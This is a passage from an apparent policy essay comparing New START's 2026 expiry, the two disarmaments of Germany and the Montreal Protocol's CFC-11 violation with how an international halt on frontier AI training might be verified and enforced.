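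New START allowed only one extension of up to five years, and Putin and Joe Biden used it in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the main limits for another year, without inspections. Donald Trump said that this sounded like a good idea, but made no agreement before the treaty ended. Afterwards he called for a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty. *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (Schneider, 2026) defends Trump's decision not to extend the limits. It quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who said that the United States could soon face two nuclear peers, Russia and China. It also quotes Under Secretary Thomas DiNanno, who called limits written in 2010 no longer relevant.

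### Ten months without limits

Outsiders have seen no rapid build-up. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimated that Russia had about 1,796 deployed strategic warheads in March 2026, with 1,596 on missiles and the rest at bomber bases. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*, by the same team, put the number of deployed American warheads at about 1,770 in February. Both totals exceed the treaty's limit of 1,550 partly because the team counts the weapons stored at bomber bases, whereas the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead. Both estimates date from soon after the treaty ended, so they give little evidence about the months since.

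Official statements suggest a loose mutual restraint. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said on 11 February that Russia would keep its forces steady as long as the United States did, and DiNanno said that the United States would expand its forces only if the president ordered it. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. However, Assistant Secretary Christopher Yeaw rejected Putin's offer to keep the limits, and Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* described it as unclear whether any informal understanding existed.

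In July Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, said Washington had not yet spoken of directly increasing its warheads but had confirmed it was ready to return reserve warheads to service (Mamrov 2026, *Гатилов*). In late October, Balzer (2026) was still arguing in *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* that the Trump administration would be right to load more warheads onto US missiles.

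Nuclear competition can continue even when states restrain their deployed strategic warheads. Kristensen and colleagues list the United States, Britain and France as countries that have decided to enlarge their nuclear arsenals, partly because of Russia's modernisation and threats. The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) reports that American officials previewed a push for tactical weapons in September. New START did not limit these shorter-range weapons, just as the Washington treaty did not limit the number of cruisers.

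Formal talks have not begun. A source told the newspaper Kommersant that there was still no dialogue by August, six months after the limits expired, according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In September, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said negotiations should have started "yesterday" because they would take so long, DeCamp reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

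On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms control negotiations. Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. The next day his deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds for expecting formal talks with the United States, with or without China, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026).

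### The third country

China is one of the main reasons the United States wants a different treaty. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that China has more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. The larger totals include retired warheads. China has little reason to accept a limit at its present size while the other two remain so far ahead. On the day New START expired, China's foreign ministry said it would not join disarmament negotiations for the time being.

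China's position may have softened since. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's statement before the summit omitted the usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before China would take part. But Trump told Fox News that China would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, which he said was hard for him to do. A cut of that size would still leave about 1,700 warheads in the American stockpile, nearly three times as many as China has.

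The obstacle is a ratio, as it was in 1934. Japan wanted the same limit as its rivals, while China rejects any limit until its rivals cut their arsenals. Both weaker powers refused a limit that would have kept them behind, although Japan had little chance of catching up even without one. An AI agreement between the United States and China would face the same problem with any third country that was gaining on them.

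### How quickly each side could build up

The United States and Russia could add warheads much faster than the navies of the 1930s could add battleships, because both kept large reserves. The Federation of American Scientists gives the following estimates, and Kristensen and colleagues give similar timescales for Russia:

| Where the extra warheads would go | United States | Russia | Time needed |
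|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | Up to 800 | Hundreds | Days or weeks |
| Submarine missiles | 400 to 500 | 200 to 300 | Many months |
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 | About 400 | Several years |

The United States could also reopen the four missile tubes it had closed on each of its 14 ballistic missile submarines to comply with New START. Congress provided $62 million in 2025 for this work, to begin after 1 March 2026. In October, Howard (2026) still counted 20 working tubes out of 24 on each submarine in *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries*, so the navy had apparently not reopened the other four.

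These reserves are an overhang. New START limited the warheads on missiles but not those in storage, whereas the Washington treaty required navies to scrap their surplus ships. Japan took almost exactly seven years from giving notice that it would leave the treaty to putting the *Yamato* into service. The United States began its first new battleship only a week before Japan began the *Yamato* and finished it eight months earlier. Japan's rivals had time to respond even though they did not know how big the *Yamato* was.

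The United States and Russia have much less time to respond, but they also need less. If Russia put several hundred more warheads on its bombers next week, American submarines at sea could still destroy Russia. The United States could take months to decide on a response without losing its ability to deter an attack. The same is true of Russia, which is probably one reason both governments have been able to wait. They may also be holding back partly because their modernisation programmes are late and overstretched, leaving little spare capacity.

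### What would change with AI

An AI build-up could be as quick as one of nuclear bombers, with a much more decisive result. Under a halt like MIRI's, the equipment for a breakout would already be installed and running, so a state could exceed the training limit within hours of the limit expiring.

Washington and Moscow have watched each other for ten months, longer than the American lead over China in AI, which Finke puts at around seven months. If the United States waited ten months to see what China would do after a halt ended, it could lose its whole lead before making a decision. A government that knew this would not wait, even if it expected its rival to behave well.

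Copying the Washington treaty's notice period would not help much either. Its two years were about half the time it took to build a battleship, while half the record time for building a frontier data centre is about two months. Even that comparison makes a notice period look more useful than it would be, because a country with existing data centres would not have to build anything.

Negotiators could achieve more with a rule on scrapping, like the one MIRI's draft applies to a state that withdraws. Governments in 1922 were glad to save money by scrapping battleships, which did nothing for the civilian economy. But AI chips earn money every day, so governments would find a rule that required destroying them much harder to accept and would be much more likely to regret it.

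Making a treaty continue by default would also help. The Washington treaty continued unless a party objected, while New START ended on its last day and would have done so even if both governments had wanted another extension. If a treaty continued by default, a state that wanted to race would have to give notice, so the others would learn of its intentions before the limits ended. This default did not keep Japan in the Washington treaty, but it gave Japan's rivals two years' warning.

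## Germany: arms control ended twice, with opposite results

Japan rejected naval limits it had helped negotiate. In the same years, Germany was under much stricter limits that the winners of the First World War had written without it, so its case is the closest historical match to an imposed halt. Foreign powers disarmed Germany after 1918 and again after 1945, and each time a German government eventually regained control of its forces. Germany started another world war twenty years after the first peace treaty, but it has kept the main promises of the second settlement for more than seventy years.

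### The limits of 1919

Disarming Germany was not an Allied aim in the First World War. *From Versailles to Baghdad* (Tanner 1992) traces the idea largely to British electoral politics. David Lloyd George was campaigning to abolish Britain's conscript army, and he could bring his soldiers home sooner if Germany had a small army. The Allies first considered letting Germany keep 400,000 men, but they settled on 100,000 because Britain accepted a smaller number in return for a ban on German conscription.

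The Treaty of Versailles also abolished the general staff, which planned Germany's wars, and banned tanks, poison gas, submarines and military aircraft. Germany had to keep troops and fortifications out of the Rhineland, the region bordering France and Belgium. The limits had no end date. The Office of the Historian's *Chapter I.—Effectives and cadres of the German Army* explains that the League of Nations could agree to change the limits on weapons once it had admitted Germany, but the League was free to decide which changes seemed desirable. The treaty said that German disarmament would make possible "a general limitation of armaments of all nations", and Germans took this as a promise that the others would follow. The German delegation had offered to accept the military terms if other countries cut their forces and ended conscription within two years, but the Allies refused to discuss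 the offer.

### What the inspectors found

An Allied commission could go anywhere in Germany at any time. It had about 400 officers and carried out 33,381 inspections in 39½ months of work, about 28 a day. It paid informers up to 2.5 per cent of the value of any weapons they helped uncover. By the spring of 1922 Germany had destroyed almost 5.9 million rifles, 104,000 machine guns and more than 13,000 aircraft.

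After a five-month general inspection, the Allies concluded in 1925 that Germany was complying with 95 per cent of the terms. But the remaining violations included a surviving general staff, irregular forces in training and arms factories that had not converted to civilian work, all of which would help a small army grow quickly. Inspectors found 113,000 unfinished rifle barrels at a factory in Wittenau, according to a report in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers.

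The most important violations took place in the Soviet Union, where the commission had no right to go. The German army worked on tanks at Kazan, experimented with poison gas at Saratov and trained pilots at Lipetsk. The generals hid the extent of this work from their own government, so even an honest minister could not have told the inspectors everything.

In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* revealed that the German army had been making aircraft, bombs and gas in the Soviet Union. The Allies withdrew their inspectors anyway on 31 January 1927 (Office of the Historian, *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*). Marshal Ferdinand Foch of France announced that Germany had fully complied. Time's *Momentous Transition* said that Foch knew better than anyone that this was untrue, but that Germany had disarmed enough to make France safe.

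The commission's final report went to the League of Nations, which kept it in its archives. It was still there in November 1933, ten months after Adolf Hitler took power, when Anthony Eden answered a question about it in the British Parliament (Hansard, 1933). That month newspapers finally printed parts of the report that a Belgian senator had made public. Papers Past's *Germany's Obligations* lists hidden arms, a militarised police force and an army whose regulations suited a great power.

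### Who could have enforced the terms

France had the strongest army in Europe, and Allied troops occupied parts of the Rhineland until 1930. Threats worked while the Allies agreed on them. In 1921 the Allies threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel region, and Germany visibly sped up its disarmament. France and Belgium did occupy the Ruhr in 1923, but over unpaid reparations. The Germans responded with passive resistance, and inspections stopped for almost two years.

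The Allies also wanted different things. France hoped to keep Germany weak for as long as possible, while Britain suspected France of using the violations as an excuse to take territory. In 1923 the Allies changed the commission's voting rule from majority to unanimity, which gave British officers a veto and slowed its work. The United States had dropped out when the Senate refused to ratify the treaty. Woodrow Wilson and Lloyd George had promised to defend France against a German attack, but that promise lapsed as a result, so France had more reason to fear Germany and less help in restraining it.

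In December 1932 Britain, France, Italy and the United States accepted in principle that Germany should have equal rights in armaments. Hitler became chancellor seven weeks later. In March 1935 he announced that Germany had an air force and was bringing back conscription. Three months later Britain signed a separate agreement that allowed Germany a navy 35 per cent the size of Britain's. When German troops marched into the Rhineland in March 1936, France would not act without Britain, and Britain did not want to act.

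The governments that could have enforced the treaty had four and a half years to do so between the return of conscription and the outbreak of war, but none did. As with North Korea, they found every response too unpleasant.

Tanner thinks historians have exaggerated the importance of the secretly trained troops, who even when fully mobilised would have been outnumbered by France's active soldiers. Weapons research mattered more because it left Germany with designs and experienced engineers that no inspector could have destroyed. AI researchers could build up a similar overhang of know-how during a halt.

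The limits may also have helped the people who wanted to break them. Wilhelm Groener, a German general and former defence minister, argued in 1933 that the ban on conscription had driven young men into paramilitary groups, including the Nazis. Groener had an interest in blaming the treaty. But foreign officers searching German factories reminded Germans of their defeat, and the Allies never carried out the wider disarmament that might have made the inspections look fair.

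### How West Germany got its army back

In 1945 the Allies occupied all of Germany and dissolved its armed forces. The American, British and French zones became West Germany in 1949, but the three powers kept control of its foreign policy and disarmament. They also capped its steel production at 11.1 million tons a year, because steel is needed to build tanks.

France wanted Ruhr coal for its own steelworks and feared what Germany might do with the rest. In May 1950 its foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed placing both countries' coal and steel under a common High Authority. The resulting European Coal and Steel Community began work in 1952 with six members. Under this form of joint control, companies kept their mines and mills, but the Authority could fine them for breaking common-market rules and could ration production in a crisis. The same rules applied to French and German steel,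 and they replaced the Allied cap.

The same six governments then tried to put soldiers under joint control. Under a treaty they signed in 1952, German troops would have served in a European army and West Germany would have had no army of its own. The French parliament rejected the plan in August 1954. Less than two months later, the governments settled for national control under inspection.

The Paris agreements of October 1954 ended the occupation in May 1955 and brought West Germany into NATO and the Western European Union (WEU), a smaller European alliance. Membership was a condition of sovereignty, as the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, points out. In return, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised that West Germany would not manufacture atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. He also gave up strategic bombers, long-range and guided missiles, large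 warships and certain naval mines.

The *Protocol Modifying and Completing the Brussels Treaty* (1954), published by German History in Documents and Images, set out how West Germany could regain the right to make certain conventional weapons. West Germany had to request the change, NATO's supreme commander had to recommend it on military grounds, and two-thirds of the WEU's council had to agree. The protocol had no such procedure for atomic, biological and chemical weapons. Like the treaties Finke examined, it did not state what would fulfil its purpose, but it did specify who would decide.

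The WEU used the procedure for almost thirty years. Hansard (1959) records the first two changes, Hansard (1961) the change on mines, and Hansard (1980) the end of the limits on warships. A French Senate report reprints the announcement that lifted the last bans in 1984.

| Date | What West Germany could now build |
|---|---|
| May 1958 | Guided anti-tank missiles |
| October 1958 | One training ship of about 5,000 tons |
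| May 1961 | Naval mines that explode when a ship passes nearby |
| July 1980 | Warships of any size |
| June 1984 | Long-range missiles and strategic bombers |

### An agency with twenty experts

The WEU's Agency for the Control of Armaments had to check that West Germany kept its promises and that no member on the European mainland held more weapons than agreed. Raflik's *Arms control* describes a staff of about twenty experts in Paris who studied questionnaires and then, after notifying the government, visited depots and factories in groups of three. They made 60 inspections in West Germany from 1960 to 1962, according to Hansard (1963), while the Versailles commission had averaged about that many every two days.

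The agency reported in 1960 that West Germany was making none of the forbidden weapons, but it was poorly equipped to check. In 1962 its staff included no experts on nuclear weapons, as a minister admitted in Hansard's *Western European Union Armaments Control*. Several members had still not ratified the convention that would let it inspect private arms companies. France refused to let it see French nuclear weapons, and Britain restricted access to its depots in Germany by calling them NATO facilities.

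The promise itself also had a gap, because it covered manufacture only on West German territory. In November 1957 France, West Germany and Italy secretly agreed to cooperate on armaments, including nuclear ones. France had invited German researchers to work in French institutions. The other WEU members heard of the agreement only afterwards. Charles de Gaulle ended the nuclear part after he came to power in 1958. Germany had also done forbidden work abroad in the 1920s, but this time its partner, France, was one of the states meant to be controlling it.

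West Germany largely closed the gap in 1975 by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which banned it from acquiring nuclear weapons anywhere. By 1984, ministers of the Western European Union (WEU) considered most of the agency's work superfluous. The WEU's *Document on institutional reform of WEU* (1984) ended the remaining checks on conventional weapons from January 1986 but kept the checks on atomic, biological and chemical weapons.

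### The settlement of 1990

When East and West Germany united, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France gave up the last rights they had held over Germany since 1945. The UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on the Final Settlement with respect to Germany* (1991) grants the united country full sovereignty and the right to belong to alliances. Germany agreed to cut its forces to 370,000 within three to four years, from a combined total of well over half a million in the two German armies. It also renounced the manufacture, possession and control of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Soviet troops were to leave by the end of 1994.

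The troop ceiling has no end date, but Germany has not come close to breaking it since completing the cuts. Germany had about 180,000 soldiers in 2025. After the WEU's members began withdrawing from the 1954 arms control protocol in 2010, Germany did not start making any of the weapons it had renounced.

### Why the second return did not restart the race

The two settlements differed in almost every respect:

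| | After 1919 | After 1955 |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The Allies wrote the terms without Germany | An elected government negotiated them |
| Inspection | About 28 visits a day, anywhere | About 20 visits a year, with warning |
| Allied troops | Left in 1930 | Stayed |
| Security guarantee | None from the United States | NATO protected both France and West Germany |
| Economy | Reparations and the occupation of the Ruhr | Common rules for coal and steel |
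| Regime | Democracy until 1933, then dictatorship | Democracy |

Nobody can isolate one cause from two cases that differ in so many ways, but some explanations fit the evidence better than others. If the amount of inspection had decided the outcome, the first settlement would have lasted longer than the second.

The type of government explains much of the difference, since Hitler wanted a war and Adenauer did not. But it does not explain why democratic governments cheated on the arms limits in the 1920s, or why Adenauer's government explored nuclear cooperation with France. West German democracy was also partly a result of the postwar settlement, because it developed under foreign protection and in a booming economy.

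Consent probably helped, although Adenauer had little choice if he wanted the occupation to end. He wrote in his memoirs that US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had told him the promise on atomic weapons would bind Germany only while circumstances stayed the same. If that is true, both men saw the promise as less permanent than its wording implied.

Strong evidence supports the view that the American guarantee and the Soviet threat were the main reasons for West Germany's restraint. West Germany faced a large Soviet army and needed American protection, so the United States could make restraint a condition of staying. Gene Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015) argues that American threats to withdraw that protection made West Germany give up its nuclear ambitions. Marc Trachtenberg's *A Constructed Peace* (1999) describes a wider bargain, in which American troops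 protected West Germany and the Soviet Union could accept the arrangement because West Germany had no nuclear weapons of its own. The Soviet threat also reversed France's old fear of German military strength. NATO wanted twelve German divisions, and by the time West Germany finished forming them at the end of 1963, its allies were complaining of too few soldiers on the continent.

After the Soviet threat disappeared in 1991, the United States cut its garrison in Germany from about 250,000 troops to roughly 35,000. Germany also cut its defence spending, from over 2 per cent of national income to little more than 1 per cent, which suggests that fear of Moscow was not all that had kept it from rearming. The American guarantee remained, however, so this does not show that Germany would have behaved the same way without it. When that guarantee came into doubt in 2025, Friedrich Merz, soon to be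 chancellor, proposed talks with France and Britain about sharing nuclear protection, though he ruled out a German bomb.

Economic integration removed one cause of conflict between France and Germany. France had invaded the Ruhr in 1923 partly to seize coal, and after 1952 French steelmakers could buy Ruhr coal on the same terms as German steelmakers. John Gillingham's *Coal, Steel, and the Rebirth of Europe* (1991) found that the Coal and Steel Community achieved little of its economic programme but gave France and Germany a peace settlement. The Community could not have protected either country from the Soviet Union.

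Lippert (2024), in *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, rates the WEU limits a success, but a country may obey limits for reasons unrelated to inspection. Raflik credits the WEU's control agency with restoring trust between France and Germany. The agency probably mattered most before it had inspected anything. The French parliament approved West German rearmament in December 1954 by 287 votes to 260, so fourteen deputies changing sides would have defeated it. Even the promise of weak inspection could have reassured that many. The agency may have helped make the return of authority possible, while doing little to keep it peaceful afterwards.

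### Where the comparison with AI fails

West Germany could give up the bomb because a stronger, nuclear-armed country promised to defend it. After an AI halt, no stronger state could protect the United States or China in this way, or punish them, and each would regain control of its AI at the same time as its main rival. The Allies struggled to enforce the Treaty of Versailles against one defeated country, and after an AI halt the states best able to enforce limits would also be the ones most likely to race.

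The second settlement is a better precedent for countries such as Britain, Japan or Germany. They might agree not to train the most advanced systems if the United States or a joint project gave them access to AI and protected them from attack. This would leave fewer racers, which usually makes a race safer in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. It would not restrain the two leaders.

If a single actor had imposed the halt on everyone, it could stay on as guarantor, as the United States did in Europe. Other states would then get back only part of their authority. West Germany governed itself for 35 years while foreign powers kept rights over Berlin and reunification, and it accepted this because it feared the Soviet Union more. Governments that had just lost control of AI to one actor might fear that actor most, and then they would lack West Germany's reason for accepting the arrangement.

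A ban tied to territory would be even weaker for AI than it was for weapons. German officers had to move tanks and pilots to Russia, whereas an AI company can rent chips in another country without moving staff there. An agreement would have to cover developers wherever they worked, as well as the data centres on each state's territory.

West Germany's limits show that authority can return in pieces while the most dangerous activities stay forbidden. Governments could allow larger models for particular uses and still ban work on superintelligence. But NATO's supreme commander, who had to recommend each change, was an American general whom every member accepted, and no official has that standing in both Washington and Beijing. The WEU also took from 1958 to 1984 to make these changes. Training a dangerous AI system in secret would probably get easier over such a period, as building warships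 in secret did not, so governments would have to keep tightening the remaining limits while they loosened others.

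## The ozone treaty: foreign detection, national enforcement

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which governments have kept tightening for almost forty years, is the best argument for leaving control with states. It restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Every country has joined, as the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes, and none has left. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, members have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. No international body owns any factories, and each government enforces the limits on its own territory.

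### Schedules, licences, trade limits and a fund

The original treaty required members only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, but later meetings made the limits much stricter. Rich countries had to stop making and importing CFCs by 1996, with a few exemptions. Developing countries had to freeze their use in 1999, halve it by 2005 and end it by 2010. The limits cover both production and consumption (production plus imports minus exports), so a country cannot comply by closing its factories and buying the same chemicals abroad.

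A panel of technical experts advises members on which uses have a workable substitute. Members first try to reach consensus on tightening the schedule for a listed chemical. If they fail, they can tighten it by a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developed and most of the developing countries voting. The decision binds every member, so no state has the kind of veto that MIRI's draft treaty would give the United States and China. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

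Governments carry out these decisions through licences and quotas. Companies need a licence to import or export the chemicals, as the WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer* explains. China also sets production quotas. For 2026 it cut the total for HCFCs, the less harmful chemicals that first replaced CFCs, from 163,573 to 151,411 tonnes, according to CHEAA, a Chinese appliance industry association.

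The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* also required members to stop importing the listed chemicals from non-members, starting with CFCs in January 1990. Bans on exports to non-members and on imports of products containing CFCs followed.

Since the early 1990s, rich countries have paid into a fund that covers developing countries' extra costs of complying. In 2011 the fund granted China, the largest producer of HCFCs, $265 million to reduce them (IISD, 2011). In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for the next three years, almost half of it left over from earlier budgets. The treaty's experts had estimated the need at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

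### Why joining became each state's best choice

A country that keeps using CFCs still benefits when others stop, so each country has a reason to let the others bear the cost. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that a treaty succeeds only if it changes these incentives, and that most environmental treaties do not.

Suppose there are 100 identical countries. Giving up CFCs costs a country $50 million but brings every country, including itself, $2 million in better health. If all of them give up CFCs, each spends $50 million and gains $200 million. But whatever the others do, each country is $48 million better off if it keeps using CFCs.

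Now suppose that members refuse to trade CFCs and products containing them with non-members, and that this trade is worth $1 million to each country in every pair. A country that joins loses its trade with everyone outside, and a country that stays out loses its trade with every member:

| Other countries that have joined | Cost of joining ($ million) | Cost of joining if the fund pays the $50 million | Cost of staying out |
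|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 107 | 57 | 40 |
| 60 | 87 | 37 | 60 |
| 74 | 73 | 23 | 74 |
| 99 | 48 | A gain of 2 | 99 |

Without help from the fund, a country does better by joining once 74 others have joined. If the fund pays its costs, the threshold falls to 49. Below the threshold, a country does better by staying out, so the treaty needs a large enough group from the start. The negotiators of 1987 therefore kept the treaty from taking effect until countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it.

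India at first resisted joining because it planned to make and use more CFCs, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. Staying out would have left it with a shrinking market. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after rich countries agreed to create the fund.

A trade ban also hurts the countries that impose it, so a non-member might doubt that they would carry out the threat. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), Barrett explains that the ozone ban was believable because members feared that production would otherwise move to countries outside the treaty. That gave them a commercial reason to shut those countries out. The threat worked so well that members never had to carry it out against a country that refused to join, according to Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009).

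Barrett thinks that a threat strong enough to keep countries in the treaty will also deter members from smaller violations. When Russia warned in the 1990s that it would miss its deadline, other members hinted that they would restrict its trade, and he thinks the hint worked. But he finds that cooperation is often hardest where it would bring the largest gains, because only very heavy penalties would deter free riders, and governments may be unwilling to impose them.

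### How foreign scientists found new CFC-11

The treaty's hardest test came from CFC-11, a gas manufacturers had used mainly in foam. Governments had reported almost no production since 2006. Old foam still leaked the gas, but scientists expected emissions to decline as the foam ran out.

In May 2018, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the concentration of CFC-11 had fallen steadily from 2002 to 2012, but only about half as fast after that. Most of them worked with the US government's atmospheric agency, NOAA, which measures the air at remote sites around the world. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, plus or minus 5,000, from 54,000 to 67,000.

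Montzka and colleagues also tested innocent explanations. Changes in how air moves through the upper atmosphere might account for up to half of the apparent rise. If the extra gas came from old foam, the foam would have had to leak about twice as fast as it had fifteen years earlier, which they thought improbable. Two other measurements suggested new emissions in the north. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by half. In Hawaii, autumn air with more CFC-11 had also begun to contain higher levels of other industrial chemicals, in a pattern that matched emissions from eastern Asia. They concluded that somebody was probably making new CFC-11 without reporting it.

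A month later, UN Environment (2018) acknowledged that investigations by the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, and the *New York Times* pointed to eight factories in China.

Rigby, Park and colleagues published the atmospheric evidence for a Chinese source in May 2019, in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*. They used measurements from stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where CFC-11 levels jump when polluted air passes overhead. The jumps had grown since 2012. The team simulated how the weather carried the pollution and traced most of the increase to areas in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Some of its members explain the work in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*.

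Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more of the banned ozone-destroying chemical in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This rise was 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. The study could not identify the industry responsible or locate the remaining emissions. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan happen to be close enough to eastern China to measure its pollution, but many other regions have no stations nearby.

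### What the Chinese government did

Chinese officials had been catching offenders for years, but on far too small a scale. From 2010 to mid-2018 they handled 14 cases involving CFC-11 and destroyed about 84 tonnes of it, according to China Daily. The extra emissions that Rigby and colleagues found would have added up to that amount every four or five days.

The government acted quickly once the violations became public. It checked 1,172 companies in the second half of 2018. Officials raided two production sites, in Liaoning and Henan, and seized 29.9 tonnes of CFC-11, the trade news site Cooling Post reported. A Chinese embassy said in a letter, discussed in the EIA's *Illegal CFC-11 production*, that inspectors had visited 19 foam companies. They had found CFC-11 at one and none at twelve, and were still investigating the other six.

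China also began to monitor carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material. In 2019 it required plants that generate the chemical as a by-product to install meters that record how much of it they make, according to a Chinese government account published by the Ozone Secretariat. Monitoring a few large suppliers is easier than searching for every small workshop, and tracking AI chips from the factory follows the same principle.

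The punishments were light. Minghe, an insulation company, had bought and used about 850 tonnes of CFC-11. The authorities fined it 700,000 yuan (about $100,000) and confiscated 1.4 million yuan in profits, and one employee went to jail for ten months, according to the EIA's *China's first prosecution for rogue ozone-killer gases*. If those were all of its profits, the fine was half of what it had gained, and a company facing the same penalties would expect to make money by cheating unless its chance of getting caught was above two-thirds.

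But emissions did fall. Park and colleagues (2021) estimated in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* that eastern China emitted about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, down from roughly 15,000 a year in 2014–2017 and slightly below the level before the violation. Montzka's team reported in the same issue of *Nature* that global emissions had also returned to roughly their 2008–2012 average.

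The timing leaves some doubt about what stopped the cheating. Emissions of chemicals associated with making CFC-11 fell one or two years before emissions of CFC-11 itself, so Park and colleagues think production declined in 2017–2018. Some factories may therefore have stopped before anyone outside China had published the evidence. The researchers still suggest that prompt reporting, followed by action from Chinese industry and government, helped avoid a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery. New foam in eastern China may hold up to 112,000 tonnes of CFC-11 that will leak out over the coming decades.

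Emissions began to rise in about 2013. Scientists published evidence of a violation five years later and took another year to trace much of the increase to eastern China. By then emissions were back to normal.

### Why an AI agreement would be harder to sustain

CFCs had good substitutes. The companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to make the substitutes, so the treaty gave them a new market as it closed the old one. A country that stops short of superintelligence has no comparable substitute. It can use weaker AI, but a rival that breaks the agreement would have more capable AI.

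The treaty's limits are also permanent, so no government is waiting for a date when it may make CFCs for refrigerators again. Even if the limits ended tomorrow, few companies would want to return to CFCs. The Montreal Protocol shows that states can maintain a restriction for decades, but its members have never regained authority under it over something they badly wanted.

Cheating on CFCs also gave China no decisive military advantage. Some companies saved money on foam, and the government could close them without weakening itself against the United States. The Chinese state had little reason to protect the offenders once other countries knew about them. In an AI breakout, the offender might be the government or a company it supports. The state would then use the police to protect the data centre, even though it used them to close the workshops in Henan.

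AI violations would also be harder to detect. CFC-11 from China reached South Korea, so it could be detected there even if China kept foreign inspectors out of its factories. Neither running a small secret data centre nor copying a finished model releases anything so distinctive.

Above all, finding out late did little harm. The extra 13,000 tonnes a year were less than 4 per cent of peak global emissions of CFC-11 in the late 1980s, and its concentration kept falling throughout the violation, only more slowly. Gan's AI rivals need a response window of about seven months, but nobody published evidence of the CFC-11 violation for more than eight times that long.

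For AI, the trade threat would probably work best against countries that import their chips, but it has limits. The ozone treaty's members considered banning imports of goods made with CFCs, even if the goods no longer contained any, and gave up because this was impractical. Countries in an AI agreement would have the same difficulty telling whether a forbidden model had helped design a medicine or write a program.

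The threat would be weakest against the United States and China. Barrett's warning about large gains applies here because a halt that prevented human extinction would be enormously valuable but might need penalties that nobody would dare to impose.

### The power that depended on outsiders

States set the rules well. They listened to technical experts, tightened the limits as substitutes appeared, and gave poorer countries money and more time to comply. States also kept the power to punish violations. China's penalties were weak, but it had the legal power to search factories and jail offenders, which neither NOAA nor the EIA had. The power to decide on restarting CFC production has hardly mattered, because members want CFCs only for a few exempted uses, which they approve together.

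Outsiders did most of the detection. The treaty relies on governments to report their own production, and those reports gave no sign of the new CFC-11. Scientists at an American agency found the first evidence, campaigners and journalists named factories, and researchers using South Korean and Japanese stations located much of the source. Governments paid for much of this work by employing or funding many of the scientists, but the state responsible for the factories had not detected the scale of the problem.

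States have been slow to fill the gaps. At their meeting in November 2026, members discussed new monitoring stations, particularly in developing countries, but could not agree on how to run them. Possible host countries worried about legal liability and control of their data, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). Members also failed to agree on measures against illegal trade.

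Measurements also show more HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas, than governments report emitting, and this discrepancy is still unexplained. It was already among the more contentious subjects in 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). In 2026 members asked for more research and encouraged each other to share measurements voluntarily. Members of an AI agreement could not wait for evidence to drift across a border, as gases do, so they would have to accept outside monitoring before anyone had cheated.
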